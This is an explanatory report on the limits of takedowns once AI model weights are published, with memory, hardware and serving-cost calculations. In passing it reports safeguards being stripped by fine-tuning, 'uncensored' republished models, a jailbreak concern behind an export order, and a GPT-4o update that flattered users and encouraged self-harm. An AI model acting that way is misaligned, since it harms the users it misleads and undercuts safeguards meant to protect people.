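# Legal takedowns of released AI model weights, and how model size and use affect control

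## What is released when model weights are published, and who can still control them

An AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's output fits its training examples better. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the output. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the files and run the model without asking the developer. If a rights holder, a government or the developer later wants a published model withdrawn, they can send a website a takedown request, which is a legal notice to remove or block specified material. The effect of the request depends on who else already holds the files and on whose computers the model runs.

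### What the files contain

Each of the learned numbers is a parameter, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 27 billion. To produce text, a program splits the user's input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It multiplies these lists by large tables of weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model this way is called inference. It ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged, so the same files work on any machine with suitable software and enough memory to hold them.

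An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about use. The term is looser than "open source", because many developers publish the weights but not the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a model from scratch without its training data, but they do not need to if they have the weights.

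A company that sells access to a model can check who its customers are, filter what they send and receive, and close accounts. These controls are part of the company's service, so they don't come with published weights. Developers may publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Safeguards trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are a little harder to remove. Users can undo them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the same 2026 paper, reports thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A licence may forbid this and perhaps let the licensor sue violators, but it does not stop the model from working for someone who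 ignores the terms.

### From the maker to a laptop

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. In its first month, the model received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face, the fastest rise in popularity the platform had recorded, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Hugging Face is a hosting platform, a site that stores weights for download. GitHub, Civitai and the registry of the program Ollama do the same for other groups of users.

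Many people never download the maker's own files, but use copies that others have converted and published under their own accounts. Some of these copies are quantized, which means each weight is stored in fewer bits so that the file is smaller and the model can run on smaller hardware. Others are in a different file format, often GGUF, which popular programs for running models on personal computers can read. Some republishers also alter the model's behaviour and advertise the result as "uncensored". All of these are forms of redistribution, and the copies can draw more traffic than the original. The figures below come from Hugging Face's own listing, *Models*, in late October 2026. The listing doesn't give a period for its download counts, so they are useful only for comparison.

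| Model | Downloads of the maker's upload | Downloads of one republished version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 117,000 | 1.38 million (GGUF conversion by the account ISTA-DASLab) |
| Flint | 14,000 | 178,000 (GGUF conversion by the account Unsloth) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.52 million | 1.73 million (modified "uncensored" GGUF version by the user DavidAU) |

If DeepSeek deleted its own upload, the more popular file would stay online. These three rows are not outliers. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. That account mostly republishes other developers' models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on personal computers. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, came second with 9.6%.

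Users also build new versions from republished copies. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from summer 2026 that ranks sources by how much other users build on them. Qwen came first, with 151,448 derivatives, and Google came second. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-adapt builds, many of them versions of Qwen, came third. By the end of November, Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网. Some derivatives are only small add-on files that work only with the original weights. Even so, someone trying to remove every version of a popular model would have to inspect a long list of uploads that grows daily.

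The last step is inference, which may run on the user's own machine. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), for example, titled a blog post of 3 November "Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too". Inference may also run through an inference provider, a company that runs models on datacentre hardware it owns or rents and sells access to the output. Providers compete on price, and open-weight models are often cheap. 凤凰网 gives list prices per million tokens of output of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $50 for Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. An inference provider's customers never hold the weights, even when anyone can download them for free. For these customers, an open-weight model works much like a closed one, and the provider can cut off their access.

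### How a closed model goes offline

A closed model can disappear from use quickly, as happened in June 2026. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a specific company that a specific item now needs an export licence. The letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within the country of the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week but had limited Mythos 5, the more capable model, to a small group, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the company understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards.

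The order barred only foreign nationals from access, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check which users it covered (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone late the same Friday. Customers who used the models through Amazon's cloud also lost access, because Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke it for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

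The shutdown took only hours because the government needed to reach just one company. Anthropic controlled the weights, and the cloud companies that resold access followed its instructions. Anthropic kept the models but stopped answering requests to them, so it could bring Fable 5 back in a day. A theft or leak could have put the weights in other hands, but otherwise Anthropic decided whether anyone could use the models.

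No equivalent letter exists for Qwen3.8-27B. Alibaba can delete its upload and close any service it runs itself. Hugging Face can remove that upload and the derivatives it identifies. Neither can delete the copy on the laptop of someone who downloaded the file in August, who can run it offline or give it to a friend on a disk. Casper and colleagues draw the same contrast with two OpenAI models. When the April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but people with the old one would have to choose to replace it.

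### The size of the main hosting platform

Longpre and colleagues made the most careful count of Hugging Face downloads. Their data run from June 2020 to August 2025 and cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, although the paper's introduction gives 1.7 billion unique downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. That removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads.

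The platform has grown a good deal since. Its listing showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, about 70% more than in August 2025. Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report, as 凤凰网 summarises it, gives a total of more than three million public models and about two million new repositories in the first ten months of the year. (A repository is one project's folder on the site. The two million include datasets and small applications as well as models.)

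Most of these uploads are rarely downloaded. Tencent's technology news desk, 腾讯科技, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reports from Hugging Face's summer review that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The site had 2.96 million models at the time, so 1.5% is roughly 44,000 repositories. Because downloads are so concentrated, removing a single popular repository can interrupt many of them. But an obscure copy with a few dozen downloads and an uninformative name may contain exactly the same weights, and it is harder to notice.

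The same review found that, among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion parameters made up 83% of historical downloads and those above 100 billion only 1%. Download counts can overstate use, because automated software accounts for many downloads of older models, as Longpre and colleagues warn. The inference program vLLM, for instance, fetches a small 2022 model called OPT-125M during routine testing, and hardly anyone then uses it. Counts can also understate use, because an inference provider may download a large model once and serve it to many customers, and the platform does not count files passed directly between users' computers. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence of how widely people fetch a model from one site, but poor evidence of how many copies exist or how much people use them.

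### Copies, computers and three aims of control

Once the weights are public, someone who wants to control their use can try to remove copies or restrict access to the computers that run the model. A takedown request asks a hosting platform to remove the files. To restrict access to computers, they would turn to inference providers and to the cloud companies that rent out accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Casper and colleagues note in passing that ending service can make a model "much less accessible", but that no reliable method prevents people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

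People who call for a model to be "taken down" may want any of three things. One is to erase it, so that no working copy remains anywhere. Every holder would have to cooperate, including people nobody can identify, because a single remaining copy could be duplicated perfectly and spread again.

A more modest aim is to make the model harder to find. The degree of success depends on how many would-be users still obtain it and how much trouble they have doing so. Removing the model from a well-known platform can serve this aim even if the files survive elsewhere, particularly if it deters casual users. Peer-to-peer sharing, in which users' computers exchange files directly without a central host, limits what removal can achieve.

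The third aim is to make the model harder to use at scale. Success is measured by how much output someone can produce, for how many people and at what cost. This aim is largely independent of the other two. If every inference provider refused to serve a model, hobbyists could still download its weights from Hugging Face. If every public host removed the model, a company that had kept a copy could still sell its output to thousands of customers.

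Whether it makes more sense to restrict access to the weights or their large-scale use depends on the harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. One person with one computer can do serious damage this way, so the availability of the files matters a great deal, and restrictions on large-scale use would miss much of the problem. By contrast, a fraud operation that needs to hold millions of conversations at once may already have the weights, but it lacks the hardware to run them for that many people.

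## How a model's size decides what hardware can run it

To run a downloaded model, a computer has to fit the model's weights in its memory. Small models fit on an ordinary laptop, where no outside company can interfere. The largest models need several servers of accelerators, so most people can use them only through a company that owns such servers. The number of parameters largely determines what hardware a model needs, and a short calculation gives a good first estimate.

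### The memory rule

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and eight bits make a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each therefore takes 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes (GB). For any model:

GB for the weights = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, and people who run models at home mostly use 4-bit copies. Actual file sizes closely match the formula. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models, lists 758 GB of weights for the 375-billion-parameter model and 75 GB for the 36-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits, the formula gives 750 GB and 72 GB.

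The table applies the formula to four model sizes. The two largest are the sizes of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which were among the most capable open-weight models of mid-2026.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit weights | Approximate price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop | Nothing extra |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | Desktop workstation with a 24 or 32 GB gaming card | $2,000 |
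| 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | Server with six 80 GB accelerators | $90,000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Cluster with at least 18 accelerators of 80 GB | $270,000 |

The prices are based on *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025), which puts an RTX 5090 gaming card at $2,000 and an 80 GB A100, an older datacentre accelerator, at $15,000. These 2025 prices leave out the rest of the machine, so they are useful mainly for their ratios. A model about 90 times as large as another needs hardware that costs over 100 times as much as a gaming card, while the smallest model needs no hardware purchase.

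Other hardware can also hold a model of GLM's size. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) lists two options for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits: a DGX Station, a workstation that stands under a desk, and a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. Apple's desktop computers are another option, because their graphics processors can use all of the machine's memory. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory.

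Published parameter counts for the GLM models differ slightly. Their maker, Zhipu, lists 744 billion parameters for GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 on its page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* counts 753 billion in the published files and states that the newer GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. The difference is about 1%, or less than 5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so both counts lead to the same choice of hardware.

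### Working memory

The hardware's memory has to hold the KV cache as well as the weights. As a model processes text, each attention layer, which relates a token to the ones before it, computes numbers that later tokens will need. Programs store these numbers in the KV cache because recomputing them for every new token would be very slow. The cache grows with each token the model reads or writes, and each conversation needs its own.

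In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI calculated how large a model a single gaming card can run. They set aside about 7 GB of memory for the cache of an 8,000-token text and about 2 GB for the software. The remaining memory on a 32 GB RTX 5090 holds roughly 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. On the previous generation's 24 GB card, the limit is about 27 billion.

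Longer texts lower these limits. Epoch AI notes that some models reason at length before answering, writing 20,000 tokens per question on average, and that the cache would then take about 16 GB. On the same assumptions, the RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters. Large models also need more memory than their weights take up. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a set-up guide for a trillion-parameter model, lists a requirement of about 640 GB of accelerator memory at 4 bits, while the formula gives 500 GB for the weights.

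Some recent designs slow the growth of the cache. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing record. One layer's summary takes as much memory as the ordinary cache for a few thousand tokens, so this design saves memory only on longer texts.

### What quantization costs in quality

Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model to a quarter of its size, but it also discards information, because four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Quantization software limits this loss by dividing the weights into small blocks, storing a scale factor for each block, and rounding each weight to the nearest of the 16 values available in its block. The scale factors take some space, which is one reason Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per weight at 4 bits rather than 0.5.

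The loss is usually small. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one large model on eleven tasks in Korean and English. The average score fell from 78.95 to 78.19, though the 4-bit version did slightly better on three of the tasks. The largest drops were about 2.5 points on each of two mathematics tests. The 4-bit version needed 57% of the memory rather than half, because the developers quantized only part of the model. They also designed A.X K2 to tolerate low precision, so other models may lose more.

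*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives the rule of thumb that ordinary models stored at 4 bits per weight score 1 to 3 points lower on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. The best laptop-sized models at the time scored in the high forties on that index.

Developers can avoid most of this loss by training the model with the rounding already in place, so that the weights adapt to it. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, did this in the later stages of training Kimi K3, and it publishes the weights in a 4-bit format. Moonshot has therefore already made the easy reduction from 16 bits to 4, and anyone who wants a smaller file to run K3 on less hardware has to round the weights to 3 or 2 bits.

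People do compress models below 4 bits per weight, usually by storing some weights more precisely than others. The laptop article describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, in which most weights are stored at about 2 bits and the most sensitive ones at 8. The file is 80.8 GB, small enough for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The article calls the loss of quality "slightly larger" than for 4-bit models but gives no measurement, so it is hard to know how much of the original's ability remains.

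### Why mixture-of-experts models need much memory but run fast

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate blocks of weights called experts. For each token, a small routing component in the layer scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. Moonshot AI's official description of its model, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which 16 work on any one token. Including the parts that every token passes through, each token uses 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or just under 4%.

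The other 96% of the parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may go to different experts. The memory rule therefore uses the total number of parameters, though the number active for each token affects speed.

For every token a model writes, the processor has to read all the active weights from memory. The arithmetic itself is quick by comparison. As Willison explains, the speed of writing depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. For a single user this sets a ceiling:

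tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth in GB per second ÷ GB read per token

The best MacBook Pro of 2025 has a memory bandwidth of 546 GB per second. Llama 3.3 70B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. At 4 bits per parameter, the laptop must read about 40 GB per token, so it cannot generate more than 546 ÷ 40 ≈ 14 tokens per second. The laptop article reports 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is larger, with 117 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active for each token. The same laptop reads less than 3 GB per token and generates 40 to 60 tokens per second.

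By the formula, the upper limit for gpt-oss-120B is about 200 tokens per second. The shortfall is probably greater for this model because reading the weights takes so little time that other work, such as choosing experts and reading the cache, takes up a larger share of the total time. The limit is more useful for ruling out hardware that is too slow than for predicting a particular machine's speed.

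Mixture-of-experts models suit machines with plenty of fairly slow memory, such as Apple's desktops, better than gaming cards, whose memory is fast but small. Epoch AI points out that a dense model generally performs better than a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, for example, the dense version has 27 billion parameters and scored 46 on the Intelligence Index in May 2026. The mixture-of-experts version has 35 billion and scored 43, although it would write much faster.

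### Kimi K3: holding a model and serving it well

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's tests, behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same week, Alibaba said it would also release the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the same family that people run on laptops, needs about one ninetieth as much memory.

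By the formula, K3's weights take 1,400 GB at 4 bits. That is 17.5 times the memory of an 80 GB accelerator, so the theoretical minimum is 18 accelerators. The actual files are larger, at 1,560 GB according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The scale factors account for roughly half of the difference, and K3 also keeps some of its layers at higher precision. Twenty accelerators would hold the files but leave only about 40 GB in total for working memory.

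In practice, operators would not run K3 on exactly 20 accelerators. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, and software that splits a model across chips works only when the model's dimensions divide evenly among them. Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, therefore suggests four servers with eight 80 GB H100s each, 32 in all. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* also describes a set-up with 32 accelerators for the H200, which has more memory than the H100.

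Newer chips reduce the number needed. Eight of NVIDIA's B300s have 2,304 GB of memory together, so a single server can hold K3. Eight B200s, the next chip down, have 1,536 GB, which is about 25 GB too little. A buyer who picks the slightly cheaper chip may therefore need two servers instead of one.

Spheron calculates that fitting K3 into one server leaves about 740 GB for working memory, while vLLM's developers write that K3 "can barely fit" there. Both can be true because the working memory must hold a separate cache for each user, and K3 can work with texts of up to a million tokens. Runpod, another rental company, recommends a single B300 server for trying the model out and for light use within a company.

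Moonshot AI recommends far more accelerators, at least 64, joined by very fast links, Hyperstack reports. This is because large services spread a mixture-of-experts model over many chips, with each chip holding some of the experts. Every token has to travel to the chips that hold the experts it needs and back, in layer after layer. On slow links, the chips spend much of their time waiting. A larger group of chips also leaves more memory for caches, so it can serve more users at once.

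A smaller group of accelerators can still be fast for one user. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that 16 GB300 accelerators generate 118 tokens per second for a single user, and 370 with speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and K3 checks them in one pass, so the accelerators read K3's weights once for several tokens.

Someone assessing whether K3 "needs a datacentre" could therefore correctly say it needs 8, 20, 32 or 64 accelerators. The lower figures are for running it at all, and 64 is for a business that wants to serve it efficiently.

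### Running the largest models at home

Some enthusiasts run K3 without datacentre accelerators. In an NVIDIA forum thread titled *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, one user describes running the complete model at home on 16 small desktop computers linked together. Another participant calculated that the cluster would need two ordinary 15-amp US household circuits, so an unusual electricity supply would not necessarily reveal such a user.

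Apple's desktops are the other common choice. InfoQ (2025) reported in November that the developer Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, on two Macs at 15 tokens per second. K3 needs more machines. MindStudio describes four Mac Studios with 512 GB each that ran K3 at about 14.7 tokens per second. Three would have had almost enough memory for the original files, and enough for slightly compressed ones, but the model would not divide evenly across three machines.

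Each Mac has a bandwidth of 819 GB per second, and K3 reads at least 52 GB per token, so the four Macs could write at most about 60 tokens per second if they shared the work perfectly. They managed about a quarter of that, and the links between them are a likely cause. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports that Kimi K2 went from 5 tokens per second to 25 when an Apple software update let linked Macs exchange data with much less delay.

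A cheaper approach is to compress the model further and put most of it in a PC's ordinary memory. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises one user's report of running K3, cut to roughly 2 bits per weight, on a machine with 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090 cards. This account is second-hand and includes no test of how well the compressed model performed.

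Fifteen tokens per second is faster than most people read, so the Mac cluster would feel usable for short answers. It would be much less usable for the long reasoning and coding tasks that make K3 valuable. A 20,000-token answer would take about 23 minutes on the Macs, 83 minutes on the PC, and under a minute at vLLM's best speed.

The Mac cluster is also slow to read the user's input, because this step depends on arithmetic, where Macs are weak. It read about 238 tokens per second, so a 100,000-token document would take it seven minutes. When MindStudio had it build a web application, the job took about four hours, compared with about 15 minutes on a cloud service. The service used other models, so hardware may not explain the whole difference, but a delay of that size would matter to anyone with many jobs to run.

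These machines still weaken any control that works through datacentres. A person who wants one long answer a day from K3 can get it at home on a machine that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Withholding rented accelerators would slow that person's work, and perhaps make it more expensive, but would not stop it.

### How the threshold moves

The memory rule is fixed, but the models that fit into a given amount of memory are becoming more capable. To estimate how quickly, Somala and Emberson first took the largest model size that a top gaming card could hold at 4 bits, using the limits described above, and collected test scores for the best open-weight models below that size. They then fitted one straight line to those scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The average distance between the lines gives the delay before frontier performance reaches a home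 computer.

The delay depended on the measure:

| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning across many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between two answers) | 12.4 months |

For example, in their data, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, in December 2024. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on one gaming graphics card, scored 74%.

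The estimate has some weaknesses. The Intelligence Index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so three of the four rows are not independent. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, which would make the real delay longer. The LM Arena result fits this suspicion, since users' preferences are harder to prepare for than a fixed exam, though they have problems of their own. The calculation also ignores people who accept slower output by keeping part of a model outside the card's memory. Including them would shorten the delay modestly.

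This estimate dates from August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work up to late October 2026, has no newer one for consumer hardware. A later Epoch AI figure, covering open-weight models of all sizes, puts them an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January 2026. It can't replace the consumer estimate, because the best open-weight models are ones like K3 and GLM.

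Evidence from 2026 suggests that small models have kept improving fast. The laptop article compares the best open-weight models that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at different dates. From May 2024 to May 2026, the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, while the best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47. Qwen3.6 27B scored within a point of the best model while taking up only 15 GB, so it would also run on a much cheaper machine. These scores are for uncompressed models, and the compressed versions a home user would run would score slightly lower.

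Larger models still score higher. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis gave both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 a score of 60. The firm sometimes rescales its index, so these scores are only roughly comparable with those from May. But the comparison suggests that a model one hundredth of K3's size can have much of its measured ability.

A test on practical work supports the same conclusion. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers could use AI on confidential survey data without sending the data to an outside company. They gave eight models 20 data-preparation tasks, such as merging several years of answers into one variable. Each model wrote and ran its own code, and the researchers compared the results with datasets prepared by human experts.

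Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that runs on a 24 GB gaming card when quantized, did best. On average it got 87.9% of the variables in a task right, and it completed 75% of the tasks without error. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 87.6% of the variables right. Its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has the same number of parameters and needs the same hardware, but got 79.6%.

Model size still affected the results in this test. Qwen3.5-9B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, averaged 68.4%, and the smallest model produced nothing usable because it could not follow the format the software required. The prompts were very detailed and spelled out the coding logic, so the results are weaker evidence of how small models handle vague or open-ended work.

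The pace of this change matters more for controlling a dangerous ability than any one model's size. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 takes over 370 GB, far more than a gaming card can hold. Epoch AI also put it six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. If the 2025 delay of 6 to 12 months held for this skill too, a model that fits on one card would catch up with GLM-5.3 within about half a year of GLM-5.3's release. That is a guess from general test scores, and exploiting software may be harder to fit into a small model than answering science questions.

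## How the amount of use decides whether a datacentre is needed

A Mac Mini can comfortably run a 20-billion-parameter model for its owner, but not for a million people. The weights and the memory they take up are the same in both cases. Serving a million people means processing far more tokens each day, which also changes the cheapest way to process them.

### From one user to a million

OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many inference providers, has some of the best data on how heavily people use models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses records of more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. By late 2025 the average request contained over 6,000 tokens, and the model wrote about 400 in reply. The input is long because people paste in documents and code, and because chat programs resend the earlier conversation with each new message.

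Someone who makes 50 such requests a day needs a model to read about 300,000 tokens and write 20,000. Raschka's *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B generates roughly 45 tokens per second on a Mac Mini. At that speed, the day's writing takes about seven and a half minutes, and the computer is free for almost all of the rest of the day.

A million people with the same habits would need 20 billion written tokens a day, or about 230,000 per second on average. If each of them bought a Mac, the machines would be idle for most of the day. One operator could produce the same output with about 5,100 Macs if requests arrived evenly around the clock. Those Macs would fill a large room, and this would still be inefficient because each would answer only one request at a time.

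### Batching

A chip that serves a single user spends most of its time reading weights, so it has arithmetic capacity to spare. Batching uses that capacity. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token of many conversations together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short texts:

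time per token = the longer of (GB of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × requests in the batch ÷ operations per second)

A model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. An H100 accelerator reads about 3,350 GB per second and does about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. For a model with 8 billion parameters, reading the 16 GB of weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. In the time it takes to read the weights once, the chip can do the arithmetic for one token in each of nearly 300 requests.

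A lone user of that chip would get about 210 tokens per second. With 300 users, each would still get nearly 210, for a total of around 62,000. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for renting an H100, the cost of a million tokens falls from about $2.70 to one cent. Beyond 300 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so each user's output slows and the cost per token stops falling.

Real services do worse than this. Users can share the weights but not their caches, so long texts reduce the savings. Mixture-of-experts models also need more simultaneous users, because the tokens in a large batch together use nearly all the experts, so the chips read almost the whole model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. By an extension of Erdil's formula, it needs about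 33 times as many simultaneous requests as a dense model before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights.

Operators can trade some of this efficiency for speed. The next figures, from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T NVIDIA Blackwell*, were measured on GB200 chips in a datacentre rack.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
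| 100 | 65,387 | $0.008 |
| 150 | 18,646 | $0.028 |
| 200 | 3,017 | $0.17 |

Doubling each user's speed made a token about 20 times as expensive, because faster service requires smaller batches. Kimi K3's cost rises less steeply with speed. On B300 chips, a million tokens cost $0.10 at 50 tokens per second and $0.31 at 200, according to Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, which repeats SemiAnalysis data.

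These totals include tokens the model reads, so they cannot be compared with a Mac's writing speed. The test replays real coding sessions, and SemiAnalysis explains that the chips take most of each request from cache instead of computing it again. If the million people's requests were similar, fewer than 60 GB200 chips could handle the average load while running a far more capable model than the one on the Macs. A real service might need several times as many, because ordinary chats probably reuse less text and people tend to be awake at the same hours.

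Home machines can batch requests too, but their owners rarely have enough requests to batch. The DGX Spark is a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. vLLM (2026) reports that one person running a 120-billion-parameter model on it typically uses less than 5% of the space for caches, and that small groups in demonstrations use less than 30%.

### Idle time, power and reliability

An inference provider can fill these gaps by serving many companies on the same chips. Some companies send requests while others' staff are asleep, so the provider earns money from the chips for more of the day. A company with a private server has paid for the server's night and weekend hours whether or not anyone uses them.

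Electricity is a small part of the cost of private hardware, and wiring, heat and noise are harder problems. StorageReview's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* reports that the DGX Spark draws 240 watts, which any wall socket can supply. At the high end, Pan and colleagues assign Kimi K2 16 A100 accelerators of 400 watts each, which together draw 6.4 kilowatts and need about four ordinary US household circuits. Running them for eight hours every working day costs about $170 a month in electricity, while the chips cost $240,000.

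Datacentre chips use power more efficiently than local chips. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran identical models on both and divided each model's accuracy by the power the chip drew. The datacentre chips scored at least 1.4 times as high. The chips were compared on one request at a time, so the result leaves out the gains from batching.

Reliability matters more to a business than to a hobbyist. *Silent Brothers*, a SentinelLABS study of privately run model servers that anyone can reach over the internet, identified 5,000 with both high capability and high availability. Even these were up only 87% of the time on average, or down about three hours a day. Few companies could sell a service with that much downtime, though a person using a model at home can wait. Providers avoid the problem by keeping spare machines, which they can afford only if they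 have many customers.

### When buying hardware pays for itself

Anyone who already has a good enough laptop can run a small model for almost nothing. For those who would have to buy a machine, a simple rule gives the time it takes to recover the price:

months to recover the hardware = purchase price ÷ (monthly provider bill − monthly power and upkeep)

If power and upkeep cost more than the provider's bill, the purchase never pays for itself.

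The person with 50 requests a day uses about 9.6 million tokens a month. *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing* (Haase, Mendling and colleagues, 2025) gives an April 2025 price of $0.18 per million tokens for a hosted Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, so the monthly bill would be $1.73. Running the model on a $2,000 RTX 5090 gaming card instead would save $1.53 a month, after 20 cents for electricity, so the card would take 2,000 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 1,300 months, or more than a century, to pay for itself. Compared with OpenAI's closed GPT-5, which cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written in 2025, the card would pay for itself in just under ten years.

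Suppose a company keeps the same card busy throughout office hours. Pan and colleagues assume that the card produces 200 tokens per second with EXAONE 4.0 32B, or about 127 million tokens a month. They also assume that a third of the tokens are input and two thirds are output, in which case the same number of tokens from GPT-5 would cost $897 a month. Electricity for the card costs $15 a month, so the company saves $882 a month and recovers the card's $2,000 price in about 2.3 months.

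Pan and colleagues made this calculation for nine open-weight models and the leading closed services of 2025. For each model, they took the price of enough chips to hold it at 8 bits per weight, estimated how many tokens it would produce in office hours, and worked out what the closed services would charge for the same number. The table compares five of the models with the most expensive and cheapest closed services.

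| Open-weight model | Chips | Price of chips | Months to break even with Claude 4 Opus | Months to break even with GPT-5 |
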